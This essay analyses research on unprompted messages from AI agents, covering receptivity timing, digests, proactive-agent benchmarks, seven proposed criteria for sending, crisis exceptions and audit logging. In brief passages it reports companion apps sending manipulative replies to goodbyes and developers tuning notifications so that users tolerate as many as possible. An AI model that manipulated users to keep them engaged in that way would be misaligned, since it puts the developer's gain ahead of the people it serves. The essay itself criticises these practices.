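Most people who don't want a message ignore it. In Steinberg's trial, the 18 women who never asked to stop left 46% of the daily texts unanswered. Most users of the Drink Less app had stopped opening it within about three weeks, whether or not it sent them notifications. One of the hospital doctors interviewed about alert fatigue reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that the doctor didn't rely on them, so a count of complaints would wrongly treat that doctor as satisfied.

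A developer can treat continued silence as a refusal. Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders* reports that the language app Duolingo tells people who haven't practised for five days that its reminders "don't seem to be working" and that it will stop sending them for now. This is a good rule for lessons, since the user can easily start again, but it would be a bad one for fraud warnings, which a user may not need for years.

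Other people try to leave but don't manage it. In the 2015 Danish experiment, 222 people clicked the unsubscribe link, but only 167 completed the next page, which asked them to choose a reason and confirm. Some of the other 55 may have changed their minds, but the opt-out count may have missed up to a quarter of the people who wanted to leave. All of them had already found the link, whereas someone who has to search three menus for an agent's notification settings may give up before finding them.

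People may also stay because they fear missing something important. In Damgaard and Gravert's model, a reader puts up with annoying emails because a later one may be worth having. Dana might dislike her agent's greetings and exercise reminders but keep them because the same agent would tell her about a cancelled flight. The more valuable its best messages are, the more useless ones it can send before she turns it off. A low opt-out rate may therefore show only that users would lose too much by leaving.

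Separate switches would let her refuse the greetings and keep the flight warnings. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that Facebook users can choose to receive notifications about comments but not friend requests. With a single switch, a user annoyed by one kind of message may turn off all of them. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) acknowledges that repetitive notifications can feel like spam and make people more likely to turn off notifications altogether.

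Facebook's software also predicts how likely each person is to turn off push notifications. A company could use such a prediction to leave annoyed people alone, or to send everyone as many messages as they will tolerate. The second use would keep opt-outs low while most people received more messages than they wanted. A low opt-out rate is therefore much weaker evidence that users are satisfied when a developer chooses messages to keep that rate down.

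Finally, people who opt out don't appear in later figures. The Danish charity's unsubscribe rate fell steadily between the two experiments, and Damgaard and Gravert suggest that people who disliked newsletters had already unsubscribed. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 users can't stand its messages, and half of those still receiving them opt out each month. The monthly opt-out rate will fall from 5% to 2.6% and then 1.4%, even though the messages are just as annoying.

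Surveys can also miss people who don't answer. In Steinberg's trial, 16 of the 21 women (76%) who answered a question about frequency called it appropriate. If the five who didn't answer disagreed, the figure for all 26 would be 62%. An audit that uses opt-outs or surveys should count everyone who started.

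## Can an agent pick the right moment?

People would have little reason to ignore or turn off an agent that contacted them only when they needed something and had time to deal with it. Such an agent has to predict whether the user needs the message and whether now is a good time to send it. Developers often combine these predictions into one score, even though one can be right when the other is wrong. Dana's agent could correctly predict that she would want to know about her internet bill but interrupt a meeting to tell her, or it could wait for a quiet moment and then tell her something useless.

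An agent should delay a message that comes at a bad moment and drop one the user doesn't need. Predicting timing and predicting need also require different information. A phone's motion sensor and lock screen can suggest whether Dana is busy, but only her email and accounts show whether a bill needs her attention. PRISM estimates timing and need separately, but most studies test only one.

### Waiting for a break

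The simplest way to time a message is to hold it until the user finishes what they are doing. Iqbal and Bailey (2008), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, built software that detected breaks in people's computer work and delivered notifications then. People felt less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately. The software found breaks reasonably well but had trouble telling major breaks from minor ones, which matters because the best kind of break depended on how relevant the message was to the work.

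Breaks in physical activity, such as stopping after a walk, may also be good moments to contact a user. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler et al., 2020) cites a study of more than 680,000 people who responded to notifications up to 49% faster at such moments. However, a faster response doesn't show that the notification was worth having.

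Programmers are useful to study because their software records when they finish a step. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code unprompted. It made 229 suggestions over five days, about three per person per day. Developers engaged with only 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they committed code (saved a finished set of changes). They dismissed 62% of those that appeared in the middle of a task, for example after they had turned down an edit. Timing may not explain the whole difference, since someone who has just rejected one edit may not want another at any time.

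### Predicting when people will answer

Health researchers use "receptivity" to mean a person's readiness to take in and use a message. *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (Künzler, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) studied it with Ally, a chatbot that encouraged 189 people in Switzerland to walk more over six weeks. Ally started conversations at random times within set periods. How readily people answered varied with the time, their location, whether they were moving, how they had been using the phone and its battery level. A model built from these data after the study was up to 77% better than a form of random guessing at identifying good moments.

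A model can show a relative improvement like this and still be weak. For their later study, Mishra and colleagues trained a model on data from Ally's iPhone users. Its F1 score was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen moments that were good with the share of good moments that the model found. The model scored over 40% better than guessing, but most of the moments it chose were still bad because the researchers had tuned it to find as many good moments as possible.

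The model was then tested live with 83 people for three weeks. Whenever a message was due, the app randomly chose whether to send it at once or wait for a moment selected by either this model, which stayed fixed, or a second model that kept learning from the user's replies. People answered within ten minutes 28.4% of the time when messages were sent at once and 39.2% of the time with the fixed model. The learning model's gain of 4.4 points could be due to chance. A bug stopped it from running for the first weeks of the study, and only 61 people received a message from it.

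The fixed model's gain is probably smaller than it looks. If a model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the message anyway and counted it as sent at a random time. The model had already rejected these moments, so if it had any skill, they were worse than average, although Mishra and colleagues argue that half an hour after a random moment is still a random moment. Judging by the number of messages in each group, at least 200 of the 1,091 messages counted as random were probably sent this way. Suppose there were exactly 200, all from the fixed model, and people answered 20% of them in time. Counting them under the fixed model would raise the response rate for random moments to about 30% and lower the model's to about 35%, reducing its gain from eleven points to five.

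In this study, Ally sent a greeting such as "Good morning" and gave its advice only after the person replied. The advice could not influence the reply, so the study is a clean test of timing. But a reply shows only that the person was free to answer, and the study did not test whether better timing made people walk more.

Another live test found no meaningful benefit from using a phone's sensors to time notifications. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* (Morrison, Hargood and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of a stress-management app with 77 people. The app used sensor data to time notifications for some of them, and notified the others within fixed periods, either daily or occasionally. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the app had too little data on each person to learn from. The groups were also so small that the trial could have missed a gain of five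 or ten points.

### Delivering messages at known times

A developer can avoid having to predict good moments by delivering messages at times the user expects. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

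These are self-reports from people who knew how their phones were handling notifications. Many of the notifications also came from friends and colleagues, so people had more reason to worry about missing them than about missing an agent's suggestions. Still, the trial supports using a digest for anything that can wait, and it didn't require a model of when people were free.

### Learning a routine

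Some messages have to arrive before the user does something, so the agent needs to predict the user's routine. Dana's agent would have to do this to remind her about a bill just before she sat down to pay the others. Oralytics, a program for adults at risk of dental disease, pairs an electronic toothbrush with an app that prompts them to brush. The toothbrush uploads data only when docked, so the app can't detect whether someone has just brushed. In the first trial, the app sent prompts at the times people had said they usually brushed.

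*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) analysed 70 days of data from 69 participants, dividing each day into a morning and an evening period. In 1,808 of these periods, a participant both received a prompt and brushed their teeth, and in 47.6% of those they brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, it came an average of 2.2 hours before brushing. Some late prompts are to be expected even when a person's routine is steady. Someone who usually brushes at eight will brush a little earlier on about half of all days, so a prompt sent at eight will often be late.

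The researchers used the recorded brushing times to compare other schedules. The table shows how often each schedule would have sent a prompt shortly before brushing, counting only periods when people brushed.

| Schedule | Up to 3 hours before | Up to 5 hours before |
|---|---|---|
| Times that people gave at the start | 42.5% | 52.6% |
| The same times, moved earlier by a fixed amount | 46.6% | 63.4% |
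| Times learned from each person's brushing | 53.8% | 71.2% |

A simple linear model predicted brushing times better than a decision tree or a neural network, probably because each person supplied at most 140 periods of data.

A new trial uses learned times with real users. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times they had given. This comparison may favour the learned times because the app sent prompts only at those times, and the prompts may have led some people to brush soon afterwards. The preliminary results don't show whether better timing made anyone brush more often or more thoroughly.

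The trial's software moves prompts earlier when a person's routine is hard to predict. Its rule is

prompt time = predicted time − α × uncertainty

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the prediction, and α sets how cautious the schedule is. If α is 1.5, the prompt comes half an hour ahead when the uncertainty is 20 minutes, and three hours ahead when it is two hours.

*SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach only on recorded data, from 68 people. The target was a prompt before at least 80% of each person's brushing sessions. A fixed lead time achieved this for about 85% of people, and the new rule for about 95%. But in both cases the average wait between prompt and brushing was about four and a half hours, by which time many people would have forgotten the prompt. When Gullapalli and colleagues counted only prompts that came within a few hours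 of brushing, they found no significant difference between the two approaches. For one person with very irregular habits, the learned times did worse than the time given at sign-up.

### Learning from who opens the app

Software can also use people's responses to learn when to message them. In LowSalt4Life 2, a later trial of the app that messages people in shops and restaurants, an algorithm learns the circumstances in which a notification leads some of the participants to open the app within half an hour. Its inputs include the time of day, the weather and recent use of the app.

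*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes what made this difficult. The team expected people to make only two to four such visits a week, which gives the algorithm about 16 to 32 visits per person after two months. The app withholds the notification on only a fifth of those visits, so the algorithm has few examples of what the person does without one. It therefore starts from what works for people in general and adapts to the individual as data accumulate. It updates only after two and four months, partly because updating takes a lot of computation, so if someone changes jobs in week nine, it won't adjust until the four-month update.

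The phone sometimes fails to report a circumstance, so the researchers added "unknown" as a category. The algorithm may also have no data on a circumstance, such as cold weather in a trial that began in summer, and may have to treat it as cool weather. Software updates disrupted data collection, but the team was checking the algorithm's output and fixed the problem within days, rather than discovering it only after the trial.

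The team compared its algorithm with simpler and more complex versions only in simulations. The simplest version did best when circumstances didn't affect how people responded, but fell far behind when they did. The most complex took more than 14 days per simulation. These results helped the team choose a design but don't show that the algorithm helps anyone eat less salt.

The algorithm learns from app openings because a phone can't detect what people eat. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that openings will become a worse guide as people learn to choose low-salt food without the app. Learning from responses also merges the two predictions again, since a person may not respond because the message came at a bad time or because they had no use for it.

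### Judging whether the user needs help

Research on AI agents has focused more on whether the user needs help. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model could decide when to offer help, leaving a language model only to write the suggestion. The small model maps how recent events on a computer relate to files, apps and websites. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and can run on a laptop. This helps an agent that checks constantly, because a language model uses computing power even when it makes no suggestion.

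The researchers compared nine ways of making the decision, using recorded desktop activity. Given one event that called for help and one that did not, the controller scored the first higher 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model and 50% for guessing. The language models were small, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model would do worse than the controller. The controller was weaker at recognizing events where any suggestion would be unwelcome, ranking them correctly 64% of the time.

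In a further test, 14 language models wrote suggestions with and without the controller, which also identified relevant files or websites for them. The table shows results for five of these models. Hits are the share of needed help that the agent offered, and false alarms are the share of its suggestions that the judge rejected.

| Model | Hits alone | False alarms alone | Hits with controller | False alarms with controller |
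|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 34% | 98% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 41% | 98% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 50% | 98% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 57% | 97% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 85% | 97% | 43% |

Even the best combination produced a useless suggestion about a third of the time. Another model, trained to predict what people would accept, judged the suggestions, so real users might have rejected more or fewer. Help was clearly needed in about a quarter of the events. If that share is lower on an ordinary day, more of the suggestions will be false alarms, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

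The improvement also came more from knowing what the user was working on than from knowing when to speak. F1 rose by an average of 16.7 points across the 14 models, and it fell by only 3.2 points when the agent had the same information about relevant files but made a suggestion at every event. Replacing that information with random items lowered F1 by 8.6 points. In a separate test on two agents already trained to offer help, the controller cut only 21% to 25% of the calls to the language model, although silence was acceptable at about half of the events.

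### When to speak in a conversation

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) isolates timing by fixing the message in advance. For its benchmark, PITCH, 89 people chatted by text in groups of two to four, either discussing research or planning a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a hotel. Group members then marked the best point in the conversation for each message and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that the message should not appear at all.

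Everyone in the group chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages. A person's best point matched another member's 41% of the time, but fell within the other's acceptable range 76% of the time. When people reconsidered after seeing each other's answers, they kept their original choice in 85% of cases, so most of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. For example, one message suggesting a snack could fit either when food first came up or when it came up again much later.

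Wang and colleagues then asked 15 language models, in 28 configurations, to place the messages. When deciding live, a model received the conversation one turn at a time and could not take back a decision to speak. For comparison, people who had not been in the chats did the same task.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best point | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
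| Models that could see five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models that could see the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When deciding live, the models spoke too early for everyone in the group 46% of the time and too late 1% of the time. The outsiders spoke too early 40% of the time. The outsiders' small lead could be due to chance, since they placed only 192 messages. The models also differed widely from one another. The best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best point 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the outsiders.

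The models may have spoken too early because they didn't think about waiting. In 93% of cases, their only written justification for speaking was that the message was relevant at that point, and they almost never considered whether a later moment might be better. Repeated checking makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the first acceptable moment comes after 25 turns, and at each earlier turn a model has a 2.5% chance of wrongly deciding to speak. It will speak too early 47% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁵). An agent that holds a message and checks every few minutes whether its user is free has the same problem.

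PITCH is a demanding test because participants judged the timing after seeing the whole conversation. It also used recorded chats, so nobody experienced the interruptions. In a live chat, a welcome message might have changed what people said next.

### What better models could fix

Better models should improve timing where the agent can already read the relevant facts. Ally's timing models had data on the battery level and whether the phone was locked, but nothing about users' plans. Dana's agent can see in her calendar that she is in meetings until noon, and a more capable model could distinguish a presentation to clients from a weekly call during which she usually answers email. Better models may also start to include waiting among their options. A developer could encourage this now by asking the model when a message would be most useful, instead of asking at every check whether to send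 it.

A better model can't find a moment that suits everyone if people disagree about what a good moment is. A personal agent only has to suit one person, but it has to start from a default and learn that person's preferences. If Dana swipes a message away, her agent can't tell whether the message was useless or came at a bad time. With buttons marked "later" and "not useful", she could show whether the agent had misjudged the timing or the message's usefulness.

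The agent will also be unable to learn some facts. Dana's calendar may show a free afternoon when she is sitting with a sick relative. Access to her microphone and location might reveal this, but many people would find that access more intrusive than a badly timed message.

Predicting the right moment is most useful for messages that can wait an hour but not until evening, such as a reminder to call a clinic before it closes. It matters less for urgent warnings, where the agent mainly needs to be right that the warning is needed, and for routine news, which can go in a digest.

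## Criteria for a message the user did not ask for

An agent has to decide whether to send a message before it knows how the user will react, so its developer needs rules that apply to the draft. The seven questions proposed below combine the demand for permission with the weighing of benefit against interruption. Under them, the agent is free to look for ways to help, provided it is selective about what it reports. Nobody has tested the questions as a set, and the support for them ranges from randomized trials to argument alone.

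| | Question about the draft | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the user permitted this category of message? | Stay silent |
| 2 | Does it tell the user something new that they can act on? | Stay silent |
| 3 | Would waiting for the next conversation or digest lose something that matters? | Hold |
| 4 | Is the chance that the user wants it above the threshold set by the user's costs? | Hold if it clears the lower threshold for a digest, otherwise stay silent |
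| 5 | Does it fit the message budget? | Hold |
| 6 | Would the agent still send it if it brought the developer no extra use or revenue? | Stay silent |
| 7 | Could someone else safely see it on a locked screen? | Reword the notification, then send |

### How strong the evidence is

The main argument for permission is that a person's attention belongs to that person, a claim no trial could establish. The health trials still give a reason for caution. Nearly everyone in them had agreed to receive messages, so there is hardly any evidence that unprompted messages help people who haven't. A user can, however, give permission broad enough to cover any warning of a serious loss.

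The requirement that a message contain new information the user can act on has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. Doctors accepted most of the rare alerts about patients' genes but overrode the great majority of repeated alerts. Suggestions to walk, which people can follow at once, had a clearer effect than advice about food. None of these studies compared new information with old in the same people.

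A user can also act on a message by stopping something they were doing. In *When2Talk*, passengers rated an explicit message as more useful than silence even in situations meant for silence, and some valued the confirmation. "Your payment went through" can meet this criterion if the user would otherwise keep checking.

Evidence for holding messages that can wait is moderate. People felt more attentive when their notifications came in three daily batches, but this is self-reported. A developer also can't decide in advance whose messages can wait. In Ferreira's example, the family's messages about school can wait, but if the family wrote that a child was on the way to hospital, that message would come first, and the agent might pass the warning from work to a colleague.

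The arithmetic behind the threshold is sound, but its estimates are poor because models misjudge probabilities and nobody has measured most of the harms. Support is better for giving each user a separate threshold. Wang and colleagues found that members of the same chat mostly kept their own view of the right moment even after seeing one another's. Bui and Evangelopoulos advise against sending new users messages that are worth less than the attention they take. An agent that knows little about its user should therefore start with a high threshold and lower it as the user responds. Bui and Evangelopoulos also argue that a programmer's tolerance for interruptions should stay private, which matters if an employer supplies the agent.

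The trials support limiting messages, but they don't support any particular limit. One digest and two immediate messages a day is a reasonable starting point, but it is a guess, and users should be able to change it. The agent should send warnings of serious loss even after reaching the limit. Since many people ignore messages they don't want, the agent should treat silence as a reason to write less. After three ignored reminders of one kind, it could move that kind to the digest, and after three more it could stop sending them and tell the user. This rule shouldn't apply to rare warnings such as fraud alerts, or to messages whose first line contains all the information.

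The sixth question is whether the agent would still send the message if its developer earned nothing from it. When companion apps answered a goodbye with manipulative replies, people stayed longer but felt manipulated. This is fair evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that asking the question would prevent it. A model can't determine the answer, so the developer has to keep predicted app openings, renewals and commissions out of the calculation that selects messages.

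The rule about locked screens is based on common sense, and it is easy to follow because the agent only has to change the wording. A sample morning brief on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* mentions a customer's changes to a $410,000 contract and a job candidate whose other offer expires at six. Those details are useful inside the app, but "Two decisions for today" would be enough on the locked screen of a phone lying on a meeting table.

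### Send, hold or stay silent

The agent sends a message immediately only if it passes all seven questions. A message that can wait must still clear the digest's lower threshold, and the case for sending it must not depend on the developer's gain. The agent drops a message that fails the threshold for immediate delivery and would be useless by evening, such as a doubtful report of a gate change. The digest counts as one message, and the agent should not send it on a day when nothing qualifies.

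Navan, a travel company, uses the same three outcomes in its software and gives the example of a traveller who can still cancel a reservation. Before sending a reminder, the system must check whether the reservation is still active, whether the traveller has already dealt with it and whether a reminder would be useful. An agent should repeat such checks just before sending a digest.

Code can enforce the criteria that need no judgment, such as stored permissions, the budget and quiet hours. Tang and colleagues describe a permission ledger, a record of what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only after the software has verified that the user gave, changed or withdrew consent, so Dana's habit of opening messages about bills can't count as consent to messages about insurance.

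If a draft fails only because Dana never permitted its category, the agent can ask her about that category the next time she starts a conversation.

### Five cases

An airline cancels Dana's 7 a.m. flight at 2 a.m. She has allowed warnings of serious loss, and she can still rebook, but the remaining seats may be gone by breakfast. Suppose a correct warning would save her two hours, waking up would lose her half an hour, and a false alarm would lose her another half hour while she checks it and tries to get back to sleep. The threshold for waking her is then a 40% chance of cancellation. An agent that has read the airline's notice is far more certain than that, so it should send the message now. If it has only seen a forecast of snow and puts the chance at 20%, it should wait and check again.

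Even a justified warning may not wake Dana. According to Apple's *Managing notifications*, a Time Sensitive alert can break through a sleep setting but can't override a muted iPhone. Only Critical alerts can do that, and Apple reserves them for urgent matters of health and safety. If Dana mutes her phone at night, she needs another arrangement with her agent, such as giving it advance permission to reserve a seat on the next flight.

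The $15 rise in Dana's internet bill is also news she can act on, and she has allowed messages about bills. But automatic payment doesn't run until the 14th, so the agent holds the message for the evening digest. It can look for a better deal in the meantime, as OpenAI promises its dots will do. If one provider pays the developer a commission, that must not affect which plan the agent recommends. If Dana ignores the item, the agent can include it once more before the 14th, but overpaying by $15 isn't a serious enough loss to justify an immediate alert.

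A missed dose usually justifies an immediate message, because waiting for the digest could mean missing the dose altogether. Suppose a patient has asked for a message whenever her pill container stays closed past nine. In the Ugandan trial, 36% of texts went to people who had already opened the container. If her alerts were wrong that often, and took as much time as in Dana's first example, they would still be worth sending if remembering a dose was worth more than about two minutes to her, and for most prescribed medicines it is worth far more.

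A message should state only what the agent knows. The agent should write "No opening recorded since this morning" rather than "You missed your dose", because the patient may have taken the pill from another box. It shouldn't tell her to take the pill late unless her pharmacist's instructions say so, since a late dose of some medicines is dangerous. The locked screen should show "Your nine o'clock reminder" to keep the name of the drug private.

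An agent should almost never send "I haven't heard from you lately." Most users have not permitted greetings, and the message only points out that they haven't used the app. It most clearly benefits the developer. The agent may also misread the silence. Feng and colleagues found that Miru's prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, but the user may have been busy.

A user can ask for contact for its own sake. A widower who likes a morning question should get one, without a remark about how long he has been away. An older woman who lives alone might ask her agent to check on her if she hasn't touched her phone by noon, and then her silence is a good reason to send "I haven't heard from you today, are you all right?"

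The hardest case is a user who says on Sunday night that she can't see a reason to go on, and then closes the app. The agent's best chance to help was during the conversation, when it could have given her a crisis line number and asked whether she would like a message on Monday morning. If she said yes, the agent should write at the agreed time. If she didn't answer, and nothing she said pointed to immediate danger, it should wait until she next opens a conversation to raise the subject again.

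An agent should ask users before following up on their health or distress, because a follow-up from software can alarm people. In 2024, ChatGPT unexpectedly wrote first to some users and asked one of them about symptoms they had described a week earlier. MSPoweruser's *Forget ghosted Tinder matches. ChatGPT can text you first now* reported that the message badly frightened that user. OpenAI later said the messages were a bug, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature*. One frightened user doesn't show how most people would react. Some people would want the agent to write without asking, because caring texts from hospitals may have reduced self-harm, but those texts came from organisations that had treated the recipients.

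### When someone is in urgent danger

If a user has said she intends to end her life that night, the agent should write once, immediately, even if she never permitted unprompted messages, has set quiet hours or has reached her daily limit for them. The same exception applies when a carbon monoxide alarm connected to the agent goes off while the user is asleep.

An exception this strong needs narrow limits. It should cover only serious and immediate threats to life or health, not threats to money or travel, since users can permit warnings about those in advance. The agent should send a second message only if it has new evidence of danger. Each message must include something the person can do, such as calling a crisis line or leaving the house. It must not show the reason on the locked screen unless the danger requires it, as a carbon monoxide leak would. Users should be able to switch the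 exception off.

Someone outside the product team should approve the list of dangers. Apple similarly requires an app to have an approved entitlement before it can send critical alerts, which appear even when Do Not Disturb is on (Apple, *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical*).

Contacting someone other than the user requires stricter limits, because it reveals something private and the user can't take it back. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice with the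 general reason and no transcript. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks the contact to check in and listen, not to act as a counsellor or crisis responder.

This is a good model for contacting other people because the user chooses the person in advance and hears about the notice first. But it can't help users who never nominated anyone, and an hour may be too long to wait. A message to the user can go out sooner and reveals less, so it needs less review.

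The main argument for the exception is that people rarely give permission for an emergency they don't expect, and someone could die if the agent stays silent. One message does very little harm by comparison. However, the agent can detect danger only if software examines everyone's conversations for it. Some people would confide less if they knew that, and might then lose a source of support. A company could also widen the meaning of "danger" until it covered anything that brought users back.

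Most of these messages would go to people who are not in danger. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are at immediate risk in a given week, and the software detects 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 999 people by mistake, so about 8% of the messages will reach someone at risk. If reviewers then keep 90% of the correct cases and reject 95% of the mistakes, 81 correct cases and 50 mistaken ones remain, so 62% of notices to people other than the user would be justified. This is a strong reason to require human review before contacting anyone other than the user.

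For a message to the user, even 8% may be enough, because most people who receive one by mistake will lose only a minute. That assumes the message helps those who are in danger, which no trial of an AI agent has established. The exception should therefore be on by default for messages to the user and clearly explained at sign-up, but the agent should contact anyone else only if the user has agreed to it in advance.

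### How published rules compare

Several companies and researchers have published rules that resemble parts of this test. Apple requires apps to get permission before sending any notification, and separate, explicit permission for marketing. The first time an app sends a Time Sensitive alert, the phone explains what that means and lets the user turn such alerts off, which is a useful way to check consent against a real example. The phone offers the choice again from time to time.

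Apple limits Time Sensitive alerts to events that are happening now or will happen within the hour. This is easier to apply than asking whether waiting "would lose something that matters", but it can be too strict. If Dana's account will be short for a payment at midnight, she needs to know while she can still transfer money, which may be hours earlier. Apple's rules are looser in other respects, since they let the app's developer judge how urgent a message is, and they set no cap on how many messages an app may send.

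Anthropic describes Duet as briefing its user each morning and then going quiet "until something needs you". This is close to a daily digest with exceptions. How well it works depends on who decides what needs the user's attention, and a developer who applies the phrase loosely could justify almost any message.

Under the criteria in *ProACT* (2026), an agent in a group chat should speak only when there is evidence of a problem, and stay silent if the group is already solving it. Likewise, a personal agent should say nothing about Dana's bill if she is already writing to her provider. *ProACT* also requires messages to be concise. None of the seven questions covers length, but a long message takes more of the user's time and so has to meet a higher threshold.

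Some commercial software already limits how many messages an agent can send without a reply. Aimdoc, which sells chat agents to businesses, has its agent consider messaging each identified contact at most once a day and stop after three unanswered messages. The business, rather than the recipient, controls that limit and can raise it to twenty. Yang's optional limit on silence instead requires the assistant to write once enough time has passed.

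tianpan.co (2026) recommends a button marked "Less, please" and a system that becomes more selective each time the user dismisses a message. The post also observes that each product team counts only its own notifications, while the user receives all of them, which is a good reason for an agent's features to share one budget. But it wants the switch that turns messages off to be the last option people reach. Someone who wants no messages should be able to say so at once, so both controls belong in the same place.

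Health trials have used similar limits, such as letting participants choose the hours for notifications, sending at most three a day, or sending none while someone is driving. Microsoft's *Guideline 3* gives driving as an example of when an AI system might postpone an alert. An agent using the seven questions would weigh the harm of interrupting a driver, but a firm rule is safer because an agent that underestimated that harm could cause a crash.

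### Objections to the test

People who want an assistant with initiative may find the test too strict. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, who was OpenAI's chief executive of applications, shares the company's view that people often don't know what to ask for. Simo also described Pulse as giving everyone the kind of support that only the wealthy have had, according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025). If this is right, a cautious default could withhold the most help from people who have never had an assistant and don't know what to permit.

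However, a good human assistant also saves most matters for a morning meeting and interrupts only for urgent ones. People who want more contact can choose it. *Optional Proactive Messages from ChatGPT*, a request on OpenAI's forum, asks for greetings and friendly check-ins that are off by default. Menshu, in *Feature request*, asks for a more proactive ChatGPT with quiet hours, a choice of topics and a limit on frequency. Two forum posts don't represent all users, but they show that a user can want both initiative and control over it.

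The default still disadvantages people who never change their settings. To reduce this, the digest could include one line about a category the user hasn't yet decided on, with buttons to allow or refuse it. Dana could then learn, without an extra interruption, that her agent notices expiring discounts. Some people who decline the digest would still miss useful messages.

Some of these questions are easier to enforce than others. An outsider can check whether a user permitted messages about bills, how many messages the agent sent on a given day and what appeared on the locked screen. The questions about novelty, urgency and likely value require judgment, so a developer could claim that anything "matters" or is "new". But users can say afterwards whether the agent judged well, and an auditor can compare their answers with its decisions. The question about the developer's gain is the hardest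 to enforce because it requires access to the code and to the measures the company uses to improve the agent. A regulator would do better to begin with permission, message counts and a working off switch.

The defaults also assume an adult who can judge what to permit and can complain when messages become a nuisance. For children, greetings and shopping suggestions should stay off, and only urgent warnings should arrive at night or during lessons. A parent could set the permissions for a young child, but a teenager should have a say in them.

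Deciding whom to warn about a user's distress is harder when the user is a teenager. OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, but only adults can nominate a trusted contact. A parent is the right person to tell for many teenagers, but an alert could make things worse if the parent is causing the distress. Teenagers should therefore be able to name another adult, such as a school nurse or an aunt.

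The rule that an agent writes less often when a user stops answering could cut off people in distress just when they are silent because they are unwell. Sending more messages would not be safe either, since some users want to be left alone and others may come to depend on the agent. The agent can ask users, while they are well, what it should do if they go quiet. One person might want the weekly message to continue, and another might want the agent to write to her sister. If a user has never chosen, any default is a guess. The least intrusive is probably a single message in which the agent explains how to get help and promises not to keep writing.

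## How a developer could audit the criteria

A developer can count the messages an agent sent without permission or over its message limit. To tell whether a message helped, the developer also needs to know what the user would have done without it. That requires logging every message the agent considered sending and withholding some of them at random.

### What to log

The log should describe messages the agent held or dropped in as much detail as those it sent. Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) recommend this in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*, after their work on HeartSteps, because an analyst can compare sending with not sending only if both are recorded the same way. The table shows a possible entry for Dana's internet bill.

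| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Email from the provider, Tuesday 10:10 |
| Category and permission | Bills, which Dana allowed on March 3 |
| Estimates | 70% chance that she wants the message; worth ten minutes if she does |
| Availability | In meetings until noon |
| Decision | Hold for the evening digest (model's choice) |
| Random draw | 80% chance of delivery; result: deliver |
| Delivery | 18:00 local time, 22:00 universal time |
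| Response | Approved a request for the lower price |
| Outcome | Next bill was $62 |

The user's response and the outcome need separate fields. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes software that records whether the user approves, changes, rejects or ignores a proposed task, and whether the task is completed. These labels are useful, but a user can't respond to a message they never received. The outcome has to be something the developer can observe whether or not the user received a message, such as the amount of Dana's next bill.

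The entry should also record whether fixed code or the model made the final decision, because Feng and colleagues found that agents differ in this. Miru's code, for example, checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers a message. If an unwanted message gets through, the developer can tell from the entry whether to change the code or the model's instructions.

Seewald and colleagues advise storing "no response" when a message arrives and the user doesn't react, because a blank could also mean that the delivery failed. In HeartSteps, the phone made the random draw for an evening planning prompt, and many of the results never reached the researchers' server. An agent's developer can avoid this by making the draw on the server. But notifications sent from a server sometimes arrive late, so the log should include both the decision time and the delivery time.

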